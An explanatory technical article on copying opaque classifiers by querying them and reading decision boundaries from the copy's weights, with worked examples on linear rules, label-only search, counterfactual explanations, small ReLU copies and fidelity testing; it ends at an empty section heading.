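# Copying a black-box classifier and reading its decision rule from the weights

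## What it means to copy a classifier and read its rule

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Many classifiers are opaque to the people who want to check them, who can submit inputs and see the resulting classes but not the parameters. One way to study such a classifier is to build another that gives the same answers and has visible weights, then use those weights to work out where the boundary between the classes lies. The opaque classifier is called the *target*, and the one that imitates it is called the *copy*.

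### Scores, boundaries and half-spaces

A two-class classifier usually computes a number, the *score*, and picks the class by the score's sign. In the simplest case the score is a linear function of the input:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here x is the list of input numbers (the features), w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of their products, and b is a constant called the bias. With two features, the score is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The class is positive if the score is at least zero and negative otherwise. Grosse points out in *Linear Classification* that a nonzero threshold is unnecessary, because subtracting it from b gives the same classifier with a threshold of zero.

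The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the score is zero. For a linear score, it is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a *hyperplane* in general. Everything on one side of a hyperplane is a *half-space*. Grosse's example is the logical function AND, which is positive only when both inputs are 1. With weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = −1.5, the scores at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so only (1, 1) gets a positive score. The boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5.

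The weights give the direction of this line and, together with the bias, its position. If p and q are any two points on the boundary, then w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting gives w·(p − q) = 0. So w is perpendicular to the boundary, and it points to the positive side. The boundary point nearest the origin is therefore t·w for some number t. Putting t·w into the equation gives t‖w‖² + b = 0, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so t = −b/‖w‖² and the distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖. For AND, the nearest point is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 1.5/√2, or about 1.06.

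Doubling both w and b doubles every score but doesn't move the boundary. The predicted classes therefore depend only on the direction of w and the ratio of b to the length of w, so they can't be used to recover the overall size of the weights.

A single line cannot separate the classes in every problem. The standard counterexample is exclusive or (XOR), which is positive when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Grosse proves this using convexity, since a half-space contains the whole segment between any two of its points. If a line separated the classes, the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) would be entirely positive and the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1) entirely negative. The two segments cross at (0.5, 0.5), so that point would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

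A neural network with one *hidden layer* gets round this by computing several linear functions, bending each one, and adding up the results. A common bend is the *ReLU*, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise; Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, describe it as practitioners' default choice. The score of such a network is

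f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

Each term of the sum is one *hidden unit*, with its own weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ. The number vⱼ is the weight on the unit's output, and c is a final bias.

Two hidden units are enough for XOR. In one solution, both units have weights (1, 1), their biases are 0 and −1, their output weights are 1 and −2, and c = −0.5. With s = x₁ + x₂, the score is ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) − 0.5, which is −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0.5 at the other two corners. The units switch on at the lines s = 0 and s = 1, which divide the plane into *linear regions*. Within each region, the same units are active and the score is one linear formula: −0.5 where s is below 0, s − 0.5 where s is between 0 and 1, and 1.5 − s where s is above 1. The score is zero on two parallel lines, s = 0.5 and s = 1.5, which form the decision boundary, and the positive class is the band between them. These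 lines are different from the ones where the units switch on, so it would be a mistake to read the units' lines as the decision boundary.

### Copying, reading, and three functions to keep apart

To copy a target, an investigator picks inputs, sends them to the target, records what comes back and fits a model with visible weights to the record. To read the copy, the investigator solves for the inputs at which its score is zero, as above for XOR. The first step depends on what the target returns. Under *score access* it returns its score or a probability for each query, and under *label-only access* it returns only the predicted class. (For a linear target with score access, a handful of queries recovers the rule exactly.)

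The work involves three functions, and it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another. The *labelling rule* produced the labels in the target's training data, and might be a physician's diagnosis or, in a toy problem, a formula. The *target's function* is what the target computes after training on those labels. The *copy's function* is what the copy computes after training on the target's answers. Training can go wrong both times, so the target may not have learned the labelling rule, and the copy may not have learned the target's function.

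Suppose inputs are uniformly distributed over the unit square, and the labelling rule makes an input positive when x₁ is above 0.5. The training data contain no points with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.8, and the target learns a threshold of 0.8. It classifies every training example correctly but is wrong on 30% of the square. Suppose also that a copy of the target has its threshold at 0.79, and that a new model, trained on better data, has learned the labelling rule exactly.

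| Model | Positive when | Accuracy | Fidelity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | x₁ > 0.80 | 70% | 100% |
| Copy | x₁ > 0.79 | 71% | 99% |
| New model | x₁ > 0.50 | 100% | 70% |

*Accuracy* is the share of inputs on which a model gives the true label. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs, from a stated distribution, on which the copy and the target give the same class. The copy in the table is faithful but inaccurate. An investigator of this target should want such a copy, because the target's mistakes are part of its behaviour. The new model is the better classifier but would be useless as evidence about the target. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a high-fidelity copy of any imperfect target has to reproduce the errors that a high-accuracy model should avoid.

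Improving a copy on one measure can make it worse on the other. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) tests four types of copy trained on signed distances. At one setting, the average classification error of the three neural-network types fell by 7 to 17% in relative terms, while their average fidelity error rose by 4 to 8%.

Fidelity also depends on the "stated distribution" in its definition. The copy in the table disagrees with the target only in the strip where x₁ is between 0.79 and 0.80, so its fidelity is 99% over the whole square but zero on a test set that lies entirely inside the strip. The strongest possible result is for the two models to be *functionally equivalent*, which means they agree on every input and fidelity is 100% on any distribution.

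### Why copying differs from learning

Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2020) argue in *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* that fitting a copy is a different problem from ordinary machine learning, although it looks similar, with the target as teacher. They take the hardest case, in which the original training data are lost, the target's internals are secret and it returns only predicted classes. They define copying as finding a model whose decisions match the target's throughout the input space.

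Unceta and colleagues base their argument on two properties of the data. First, a target, as they define it, gives each input one class, so a copy with enough capacity can always fit the recorded answers without error. With ordinary, noisy training labels, two patients with identical measurements can have different diagnoses, and then no function of the measurements fits both. Second, the investigator can produce more data at will by inventing inputs and querying the target. The remaining error arises because the queried inputs don't cover all possible inputs, and more queries can in principle push it towards zero.

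Copying has no label noise to fit, which changes how one chooses the copy's complexity. In ordinary learning, a perfect fit to the training data may mean the model has fitted the noise, and the usual remedy is to tune complexity on held-out data. For copying, Unceta and colleagues propose looking for the simplest copy whose error on the queries stays within a small tolerance of the best achievable, and they show on a toy problem that this tuning can happen during training. Preferring simple copies also helps anyone who has to read the result.

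The guarantee holds only "in principle", and two practical obstacles are common. The copy's model type may be unable to represent the target's boundary, as when a linear model is used to copy a curved boundary, and more queries cannot fix this. One class may also occupy so little of the input space that random queries rarely land in it. Unceta and colleagues encountered both problems when they trained targets on 60 public datasets and copied each with a million random queries. The accuracies of decision-tree and random-forest copies were around those of their targets, while those of logistic-regression copies, which are linear, deviated more widely. On three datasets, random querying found only a small fraction of points for at least one class until the experimenters forced the classes into balance. They warn that low error on synthetic queries does not guarantee a good copy.

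One of their target models, for a dataset of heart ultrasound records, had an accuracy of only 0.3. They kept it in the study to illustrate that a copy can only be as good as its original, since even a perfect copy of this model would be wrong on 70% of cases.

### The rule-extraction work of the 1990s

Copying a classifier and reading its rule are both old techniques. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on turning trained networks into readable rules and dates the first method to 1988. Research surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived when interpretability became a concern again.

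The field's vocabulary comes from *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). Andrews and colleagues feared that networks would fall short of their potential without some capacity for explanation. They classified methods partly by how much each one uses the network's internals. *Pedagogical* methods use only the network's answers. *Decompositional* methods extract a rule for each hidden and output unit from the weights, then chain these rules together. *Eclectic* methods examine the units but state their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs. *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) later extended the scheme to more kinds of network.

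Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models From Trained Neural Networks*, gives a small example of reading rules from weights. A network without hidden units has five yes-or-no inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and it outputs 1 when the total is above zero. If x₁ is off, the total cannot exceed 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so x₁ must be on for the output to be 1. With x₁ on, the other inputs have to contribute more than 3. Either x₂ or x₃ is enough if x₅ is off, and both are needed if x₅ is on. Craven writes this as three if-then rules, which match the network on all 32 possible inputs. The rules describe the half-space 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ > 9, restricted to the corners of a cube.

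TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is the best-known method that uses only a network's answers. It grows a decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of tests that each send it down one branch or another. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because few training examples get that far. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests above the current branching point and queries the network for their classes, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test. It always expands the branch where the tree's fidelity to the network can improve most, estimated as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

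Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN in four domains, on networks with at most 40 hidden units, and limited the trees to 15 internal tests. On held-out data, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of examples. They were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data, although the advantage was not statistically significant in the domain of promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins). In that domain, the tree matched the true labels slightly more often (87.6% of examples) than it matched the network (85.7%).

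Copying a classifier and then reading the copy combines the two traditions. The copying step is pedagogical because it needs only the target's answers. The reading step is decompositional because it examines weights, though they are the copy's rather than the target's. TREPAN needs no separate reading step because its copy is a tree, which is readable if it is modest in size. But a tree that compares one feature at a time with a threshold can only approximate a slanted line such as x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 with a staircase, and a closer fit takes more steps. A linear model or a small ReLU network can represent the line exactly. Such rules, which are inequalities over weighted sums of features, are called *oblique rules* in the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues.

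### What counts as an explanation

Craven defined rule extraction as producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. For the basic case here, we can define an explanation more specifically as a short statement of the target's boundary that predicts its answers on new inputs.

If we now treat the XOR network as an opaque target, "positive when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5" is an explanation in this sense. Given the new input (0.3, 0.9), anyone can compute the sum, 1.2, predict the positive class, and query the target to check. The network's nine parameters define the same boundary, but few people could predict the class by reading them. "The answer depends on the sum of the inputs" is short and true, but it doesn't predict any particular answer. A table of past queries doesn't qualify because an explanation must work on new inputs,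 and the table covers only the recorded ones.

The standard does not require the explanation to match the labelling rule, and in the example with the threshold at 0.8 a correct explanation would not match it. Passing the test on one set of new inputs does not establish the rule for all inputs, because copies that agree on the available data can follow different rules elsewhere. The standard also does not require an account of the target's internal workings. Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, does not change the network's behaviour. The sentence about x₁ + x₂ would be equally correct for every network rescaled in this way, and for a network that produced the same band with two hundred units.

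## Recovering a straight-line rule from queries

When the target's score is a linear function of its inputs, copying and reading can both be exact. A few queries determine the copy's weights, and the weights state the rule. Take a target with two features that returns the probability of the positive class:

p = sigmoid(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5)

The *sigmoid* function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 when the score is zero, so the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. Classifiers of this form are *logistic regressions*. Suppose the investigator knows the form but not the numbers 3, 4 and −5.

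### Solving for the weights

The investigator can undo the sigmoid, because ln(p/(1 − p)), the *log-odds*, equals the score. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and bias, and three queries are enough to solve for the three unknowns.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.0067 | −5 | b = −5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.1192 | −2 | w₁ + b = −2 |
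| (0, 1) | 0.2689 | −1 | w₂ + b = −1 |

Subtracting the bias gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 5/5 = 1 unit from the origin, and its nearest point is (0.6, 0.8).

A linear rule with d features has d weights and one bias, so the investigator needs d + 1 queries that do not all lie on one hyperplane. In two dimensions, for example, a third query on the line through the other two only gives an equation that already follows from theirs.

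In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same class as its target on every input they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

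They also tested the method on Amazon's machine-learning service as it was in 2016. The service trained logistic regressions for customers, who could query the models but not download them. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only models in their own accounts. One of these sorted handwritten digits into ten classes using 64 features. It had a list of weights and a bias for each class, or 10 × 65 = 650 unknowns, and they copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds, at a cost of seven cents. (In principle 65 exact answers would do, because the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is linear in the inputs.)

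Copying their other large example, a model that predicted income, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents. Before applying the weights, the service turned each category into a separate yes-or-no feature and cut each numerical feature into bins. The experimenters found the bin edges by varying one feature at a time and looking for jumps in the output, and the 1,485 queries include this search. Both copies matched their targets on all tested inputs. But the income rule was linear only in the bins, so a numerical feature's contribution could go up and down in steps as its original value increased.

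### Rounded probabilities

The rule can be recovered exactly only if the classifier returns exact probabilities. If the 3-4-5 target rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the three queries return 0.01, 0.12 and 0.27. The log-odds are then −4.60, −1.99 and −0.99, which give a rule of about 2.60x₁ + 3.60x₂ = 4.60. This line crosses the x₁ axis at 1.77 instead of 1.67 and the x₂ axis at 1.28 instead of 1.25.

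Nearly all of the error comes from the query at (0, 0), where the log-odds are off by 0.40, compared with less than 0.01 at the other two points. This error also affects both weights, because the investigator finds them by subtracting the bias, which is the log-odds at (0, 0).

The sigmoid is steepest at the boundary and almost flat far from it, so the same small error in p causes a larger error in the log-odds far from the boundary. An error of Δp changes the log-odds by roughly Δp/(p(1 − p)), which is 4Δp at p = 0.5 but about 101Δp at p = 0.01. Rounding to two decimals moves p by at most 0.005, which shifts the log-odds by at most about 0.02 at the boundary. But all log-odds between about −5.3 and −4.2 are reported as p = 0.01, and anything lower is reported as 0.00, which has no finite log-odds.

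The estimate improves if the investigator replaces the bad query, (0, 0), with (1, 1). The target returns 0.88 there, and the solution becomes about 2.99x₁ + 3.98x₂ = 4.98. This line crosses the axes at 1.667 and 1.250, which is correct to three decimals. Queries should be near the boundary but far apart from each other, because solving for the weights divides the errors by the distances between queries. Extra queries also help, since a least-squares fit averages out some of the rounding error.

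For models with several classes, Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding the confidence scores to four or five decimals did not affect their copies. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies worse, but they were still much better than copies made from class labels alone.

### When the target returns only the class

With label-only access, the investigator has no equations to solve but can still find points on the boundary by repeated halving. In the example, (0, 0) is negative and (2, 0) is positive, so the boundary crosses the segment between them. The midpoint (1, 0) is negative, so the crossing lies between 1 and 2. The point (1.5, 0) is negative, (1.75, 0) is positive and (1.625, 0) is negative. After 11 halvings, the remaining interval is less than 0.001 wide and contains the crossing at (1.667, 0). Halving between (0, 0) and (0, 2) gives the other crossing, (0, 1.25).

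This takes 25 queries: three endpoints and 22 midpoints. Ten more halvings on each axis would add about three decimal places.

The line through the two crossings is x₁/1.667 + x₂/1.25 = 1, or 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1, which is the same line as 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5. The label at (0, 0) shows which side is negative. But the labels don't determine the overall size of the weights, which controls how fast the probability changes near the boundary. At (1, 1) the target's probability is 0.88. A copy with weights 0.6 and 0.8 and bias −1 would give 0.60, and one with weights 30 and 40 and bias −50 would give almost exactly 1.

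If each of d axes crosses the boundary within the search range, a search with k halvings per axis takes 1 + d(k + 1) queries in total. For 100 features and 11 halvings, that is 1,201 queries, compared with 101 when the classifier returns scores.

Searching along the axes from the origin fails when the boundary is parallel to one of them. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) gives a method that avoids this problem. Lowd and Meek wanted to know how spammers might learn enough about a filter to get past it, and they assumed that the attacker starts with one positive and one negative example. The following steps apply the method to the 3-4-5 target, with (2, 2) as the positive example and (0, 0) as the negative one.

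1. Change the positive example into the negative one, one feature at a time, until the class flips. Here (0, 2) is still positive and (0, 0) is negative, so x₂ matters and its weight is positive. Set that weight to 1, since the overall scale is arbitrary.
2. Halve along x₂ to find the boundary at (0, 1.25), then step back by 1 to (0, 0.25). The score there is −1 in the new units.
3. From that point, increase x₁ until the class flips, which happens at x₁ = 4/3. A change of 4/3 has made up a deficit of 1, so the weight of x₁ is 3/4.

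The result is 0.75x₁ + x₂ = 1.25, which is 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5 divided by 4. With more features, the investigator repeats the last step for each one. Changing a feature with zero weight never flips the class, so the investigator has to stop after a very large change in each direction and record a zero. The investigator must therefore assume a minimum size for any nonzero weight relative to the others. Finding the first relevant feature takes at most d queries. After that, halving the permitted error takes about one more query per feature.

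Tramèr and colleagues found that Lowd and Meek's method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the 41 needed for the same models when they returned probabilities. Training a copy on the labels of well-chosen queries took 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement with the original.

Halving requires features that can take intermediate values. Lowd and Meek prove that if all the features are yes-or-no, even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the class is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof uses a classifier with a whole-number threshold and whole-number weights, except for one weight between 0 and 1. The feature with that weight can change the class only if some subset of the other weights adds up exactly to the threshold, and finding such a subset is a well-known hard problem.

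### Checking that the rule is linear

A perfect fit to d + 1 queries is no evidence that the target is linear, because some linear score fits any d + 1 answers from suitably placed points. Suppose the target is really

p = sigmoid(3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₁x₂ − 5)

The product x₁x₂ is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the investigator gets the same three answers as before and solves for the same line. A fourth query at (1, 1) exposes the mistake, because the solved rule predicts a probability of 0.88 and the target returns 0.95. Queries that change several features at once are a better check than more queries along the axes.

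A failed prediction does not prove that the boundary is curved, because the target might pass a linear score through a function other than the sigmoid. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, note that the boundary is still a hyperplane if that function always rises or always falls. The investigator then needs a check that uses only the classes the target returns.

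The convexity argument that rules out a line for XOR also provides a test for linearity. If two points are in the same class but their midpoint is not, the rule isn't linear. The investigator should test pairs from both classes, because a nonlinear rule can pass on one of them. If the positive region were a disc, for instance, every positive pair would pass, and only negative pairs on opposite sides of the disc could fail.

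Random pairs are a weak test when most of their midpoints land far from the boundary. If the investigator has already found two crossings, testing halfway between them is better. In the example, the midpoint of (1.667, 0) and (0, 1.25) is (0.833, 0.625), which must be on the boundary if the rule is linear. Queries just either side of it, at (0.82, 0.62) and (0.84, 0.63), should then return negative and positive respectively. The linear target passes this test, but the target with the product term, which has the same two crossings, returns positive both times.

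### Converting weights to original units

Many models are trained on *standardised* features: for each feature, the developer subtracts the mean m and divides by the standard deviation s. If the copy's score is u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + c, where zⱼ = (xⱼ − mⱼ)/sⱼ, then substituting for each zⱼ gives the weights in original units:

wⱼ = uⱼ/sⱼ and b = c − u₁m₁/s₁ − u₂m₂/s₂

Suppose z₁ is age, standardised with a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 10, and z₂ is blood pressure, standardised with a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20. In the original units, the score 3z₁ + 4z₂ − 5 becomes 0.3 × age + 0.2 × pressure − 44, so the class is positive when 0.3 × age + 0.2 × pressure is at least 44. For a person aged 60 with a pressure of 140, both versions give a score of 2.

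Blood pressure has the larger weight in standardised units and the smaller one in original units. Both orderings are correct, because the standardised weights give the effect of one standard deviation, while the converted weights give the effect of one year or one unit of pressure. The distance from the average person to the boundary also changes with the units. It is 1 in standardised units, but in original units it mixes years with units of pressure and has no useful meaning.

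If the target standardises its inputs internally, the investigator doesn't need to know the means and standard deviations. Tramèr and colleagues point out that one can treat the scaling as part of the weights, so solving the equations from unscaled queries gives the weights in original units. The queries should still be near typical values, because at age 0 and pressure 0 the score is −44, and any service that rounds its probabilities would return zero.

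### What a fixed table of labelled points leaves open

Sometimes the investigator has a table of past decisions and can't make new queries. Suppose the table for the 3-4-5 target lists (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) as negative and (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) as positive. The target's line fits all six points, but so does x₁ + x₂ = 1.2. The target's line classifies (1, 0.4) as negative and the other line classifies it as positive, and the investigator can't tell from the table which is right.

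The queries settle the class of other points, including some outside the area the table covers. The point (−1, −1) must be negative because the class has already changed from positive to negative by (0, 0) on the straight path from (1, 1), and a linear rule can't change it back. Similarly, (3, 0) must be positive because it lies beyond (2, 0) on the straight path from (1, 0).

Otto and colleagues turn this into a general test. To check whether a new point must be negative, they compute the largest score that any linear rule consistent with the table could give it. If that score is zero or less, every consistent rule puts the point on the negative side or exactly on the boundary. The matching test for the positive class uses the smallest score. Both are linear programs, optimisation problems that standard software solves quickly. An investigator can therefore identify which new inputs have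 a class that the table determines, without choosing a particular line. The results are reliable only if the target is linear, and six points give little evidence for that.

### Counterfactual explanations

Some services explain a decision by giving a *counterfactual*, the smallest change to the input that would have produced the other class. For instance, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the application would have succeeded with a somewhat higher income and a smaller debt. An investigator learns far more from a counterfactual than from a label.

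If the service measures change by straight-line distance, the counterfactual for (0, 0) in the example is the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8). The step from (0, 0) to that point has the same direction as the weights, so the investigator can use (0.6, 0.8) as the weights. The threshold is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the investigator recovers the line 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1 from one counterfactual instead of the 22 halvings.

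Otto and colleagues prove that one counterfactual determines the hyperplane for any number of features, provided that the distance measure is differentiable everywhere except at zero. One label query then shows which side is positive. It is plausible that one counterfactual is enough, because a hyperplane in d dimensions has d free parameters once scale is ignored, and a counterfactual supplies d numbers.

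Counterfactuals reveal less under other distance measures. Suppose the service minimises the sum of the changes to all features. The smallest change that flips the class then moves only the feature with the largest weight, so the counterfactual for (0, 0) is (0, 1.25). This point is on the boundary, but the step towards it doesn't give the boundary's direction. A second counterfactual, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), gives another boundary point, which determines the line. Otto and colleagues show that, with distance measures of this kind, d + 1 counterfactuals are enough for d features unless the first query lands on the boundary, in which case their method can need up to 2d − 1.

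A tiny change to a counterfactual on the boundary can reverse its class again. Some methods therefore return a *robust* counterfactual, which lies far enough past the boundary that no change up to a stated size reverses the decision. If the investigator knows that size, one robust counterfactual and one label are enough to recover the rule under a smooth distance, and d + 1 of each are enough under a non-smooth one.

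An investigator who doesn't know how far past the boundary the returned point is can ask for the counterfactual of the counterfactual. *DualCF* (2022) proposes this method and shows that such a pair is enough to copy a linear target with 100% agreement. Suppose the service always stops where the new class has a probability of 0.73, which corresponds to a score of 1 or −1. From (0, 0), it returns (0.72, 0.96), and from there it returns (0.48, 0.64). The midpoint of the two returned points, (0.6, 0.8), is on the boundary, and the line between them is parallel to the weight vector.

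The proofs by Otto and colleagues assume that the investigator may query any real-valued input and that the service finds the true minimum. In practice, some features are categorical or cannot change, and many services use approximate search. Even a small search error can change the recovered line. For example, if the service answers the query at (0, 0) with (0.7, 0.75), which is 3% further away than the true nearest point, the one-query calculation gives a line that crosses the x₁ axis at 1.50 instead of 1.67.

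## Training a copy when the rule is not a straight line

If a target fails the checks for linearity, the investigator can't solve for a known form and has to fit a flexible model to the target's answers. A network with one hidden layer is a sensible choice for a copy that someone will read later. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Fix the input domain, meaning the features and the range of each.
2. Draw points from the domain and set some aside for testing.
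3. Query the target at these points.
4. Train a small network on the answers.
5. Measure fidelity on the points set aside.
6. Train more copies from different random starting weights, query the target where the copies disagree, add the answers to the training set and retrain.
7. Stop when the copies meet a criterion chosen in advance.

A provider's terms may forbid copying a model by querying it, so the investigator should check the current terms first. OpenAI's terms, for example, have banned attempts to reverse-engineer its models.

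The XOR network can serve as the target again. On the unit square, it returns the positive class when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. This band covers 75% of the square, and the two negative corners cover 12.5% each.

### Where to draw the points

A rule read from the copy applies only inside the domain, so the ranges should cover every input the investigator wants to explain. Within the domain, the points can resemble real data or be spread evenly.

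Training on points that resemble real data focuses the copy on the kinds of input the target will receive. But as Unceta and colleagues point out, real data may be scarce around the boundary, and a copy fitted to such data can behave quite differently from the target there. Evenly spread points cover these gaps only when there are few features, because a grid with ten values per feature has 100 points for two features and ten billion for ten.

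Spreading queries evenly also undersamples the small classes that Unceta and colleagues had trouble finding. With N queries drawn uniformly at random, the sampling error for a class that fills a share p of the domain shrinks only as 1/√(Np). Twenty such queries on the XOR square have a 7% chance of all missing the upper negative corner.

For images, unrealistic inputs can make a copy worse. The evidence comes from *distillation*, which means training one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, usually to get a smaller or more accurate model. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, 2021) tried adding noise images and images from unrelated sources to the student's training data. Both lowered the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher, compared with only flipping and cropping the original images.

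With a handful of features, training on a mixture of both kinds of point is reasonable, but the investigator should test on each kind separately.

### Scores or labels

If the target returns scores, the investigator should normally use them. Tramèr and colleagues copied networks with one hidden layer of 20 units by training networks of the same shape on the targets' answers. When the targets returned probabilities, 5,410 queries on average were enough for more than 99.9% agreement. When they returned only classes, 20 times as many queries (108,200) gave lower agreement, 99.16% on test data and 98.24% on uniform inputs.

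Scores seem to help most when data are scarce. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical students, one on the teacher's scores and one on the true labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, students given a tenth of the teacher's data reached 35% accuracy when trained on labels and 61% when trained on scores. With all the data, the gap was only two points. Spreading some of each label's weight evenly across the wrong classes added less than half a point with either amount of data, so the benefit came from the teacher's particular scores. But the experiment measured accuracy rather than fidelity, and it compared scores with true labels rather than with the teacher's predicted classes.

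Scores also give clues about what form the copy should take. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues trained 5,000 digit classifiers of known design, then trained another network to infer a classifier's design from its answers to 100 queries. Averaged over 12 properties, such as the type of nonlinear function and the number of layers, the inferences were correct 73.4% of the time when the classifier returned probabilities and 39.5% when it returned only the class. Guessing would have been correct 34.9% of the time. An investigator who sees only the class therefore has to find a suitable form mostly by trial and error.

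A narrow network trained to match raw scores may use its few units to fit large scores far from the boundary, where errors don't change the class. Matching probabilities avoids much of this problem, because the sigmoid is almost flat there.

Some targets give different answers when the same query is repeated. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, studied image classifiers that turn each pixel into random pulses. For each input, they estimated how often the target returned its own most common answer. Averaged over inputs, this share is the highest fidelity any copy can reach when tested against single answers. For their digit classifier, this ceiling was 99.7% on test images but only 63.6% on uniformly random ones. Across three datasets, copies of the random targets agreed with them 38% less often on random images than copies of ordinary networks did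 with theirs. Adjusting for the ceiling reduced the difference to 8%.

If the target's answers to the same input vary, repeating each query and keeping the majority answer reduces the errors. When a two-class target gives its less common answer 20% of the time, the majority of five queries is wrong about 6% of the time. With five queries per input, the same total number of queries covers a fifth as many inputs.

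### Width and weight penalties

A copy with one hidden unit can only have a single straight boundary. On the XOR square, its best boundary cuts off one negative corner, which gives a fidelity of 87.5%. Two units are enough in principle, but training may not find the solution. If a ReLU unit initially outputs zero at every training point, small changes to its weights don't affect the network's output, so training never adjusts it. A wider network is more likely to succeed because it has spare units.

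Extra units make the copy harder to read. With two features, each unit switches on at a line, and h lines can divide the plane into as many as 1 + h + h(h − 1)/2 regions, each with its own formula for the score. The maximum is 4 regions for two units, 37 for eight and 1,276 for fifty.

A practical compromise is to try widths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with several random starts for each, and keep the narrowest copy whose fidelity is close to the best. This follows Unceta and colleagues' preference for the simplest copy, within a small tolerance. On their toy problem, simplifying the copy also made it more faithful on new points.

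A copy's weights can grow without limit if the investigator trains it on labels. Once the copy classifies every training point correctly, doubling its output weights and final bias makes its predictions more confident and lowers the usual training loss without moving the boundary. The standard remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights.

This penalty also fixes the scaling between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. The second unit of the XOR network has incoming weights (1, 1), whose length is 1.41, and an output weight of −2. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by 1.19 and dividing the output weight by 1.19 leaves the function unchanged and makes both lengths 1.68. If the penalty leaves out the bias, this makes the unit's sum of squared weights as small as rescaling can make it. A penalty on absolute values tends to push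 unneeded weights towards zero, which makes it easier to see which features matter.

Too heavy a penalty changes the rule that the copy learns. In the extreme case, the copy of the XOR target predicts the positive class everywhere and still has a fidelity of 75%. A lighter penalty can still remove a feature that the target uses on only a few inputs, because dropping it barely lowers fidelity. The investigator should raise λ in steps, go back to the last value before fidelity starts to fall, and then check any feature that has disappeared from the copy by varying it in queries to the target.

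### Measuring fidelity

To estimate fidelity, the investigator draws fresh points from a stated distribution and counts how often the copy and target disagree. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n independent points is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 2% and n = 150, this is 4.8%. So if the copy and target agree on all 150 points, the investigator can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that they disagree on less than about 2% of inputs drawn from the same distribution.

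If the copy and the original agree on all n points, the upper limit on their disagreement rate is about 3/n. Getting that limit below 1% takes 299 points, and below 0.1% takes nearly 3,000. If they disagree on 3 of 150 points, the observed rate is 2% but the upper limit is about 5.1%.

These limits matter most when the investigator has few real records. With only 150, there is a 22% chance that none falls in a region that holds 1% of real inputs, so the test could miss a copy that is wrong throughout that region. Invented inputs don't help with this test because they may not be distributed like real ones. The best plan is usually to train on invented inputs, including small variations on inputs known to be typical, and save all 150 records for the final test. The investigator could also split the records into five parts and test on each in turn after training on the other four. This uses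 every record for both training and testing, but it tests five different copies rather than the one the investigator will read.

The investigator should use the final test set once. If ten copies each disagree with the target on 2% of inputs, and the investigator tests each on a new set of 150 points, there is a 39% chance that at least one copy gets a perfect score. Quoting only that copy's result would be misleading.

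### Why the test distribution matters

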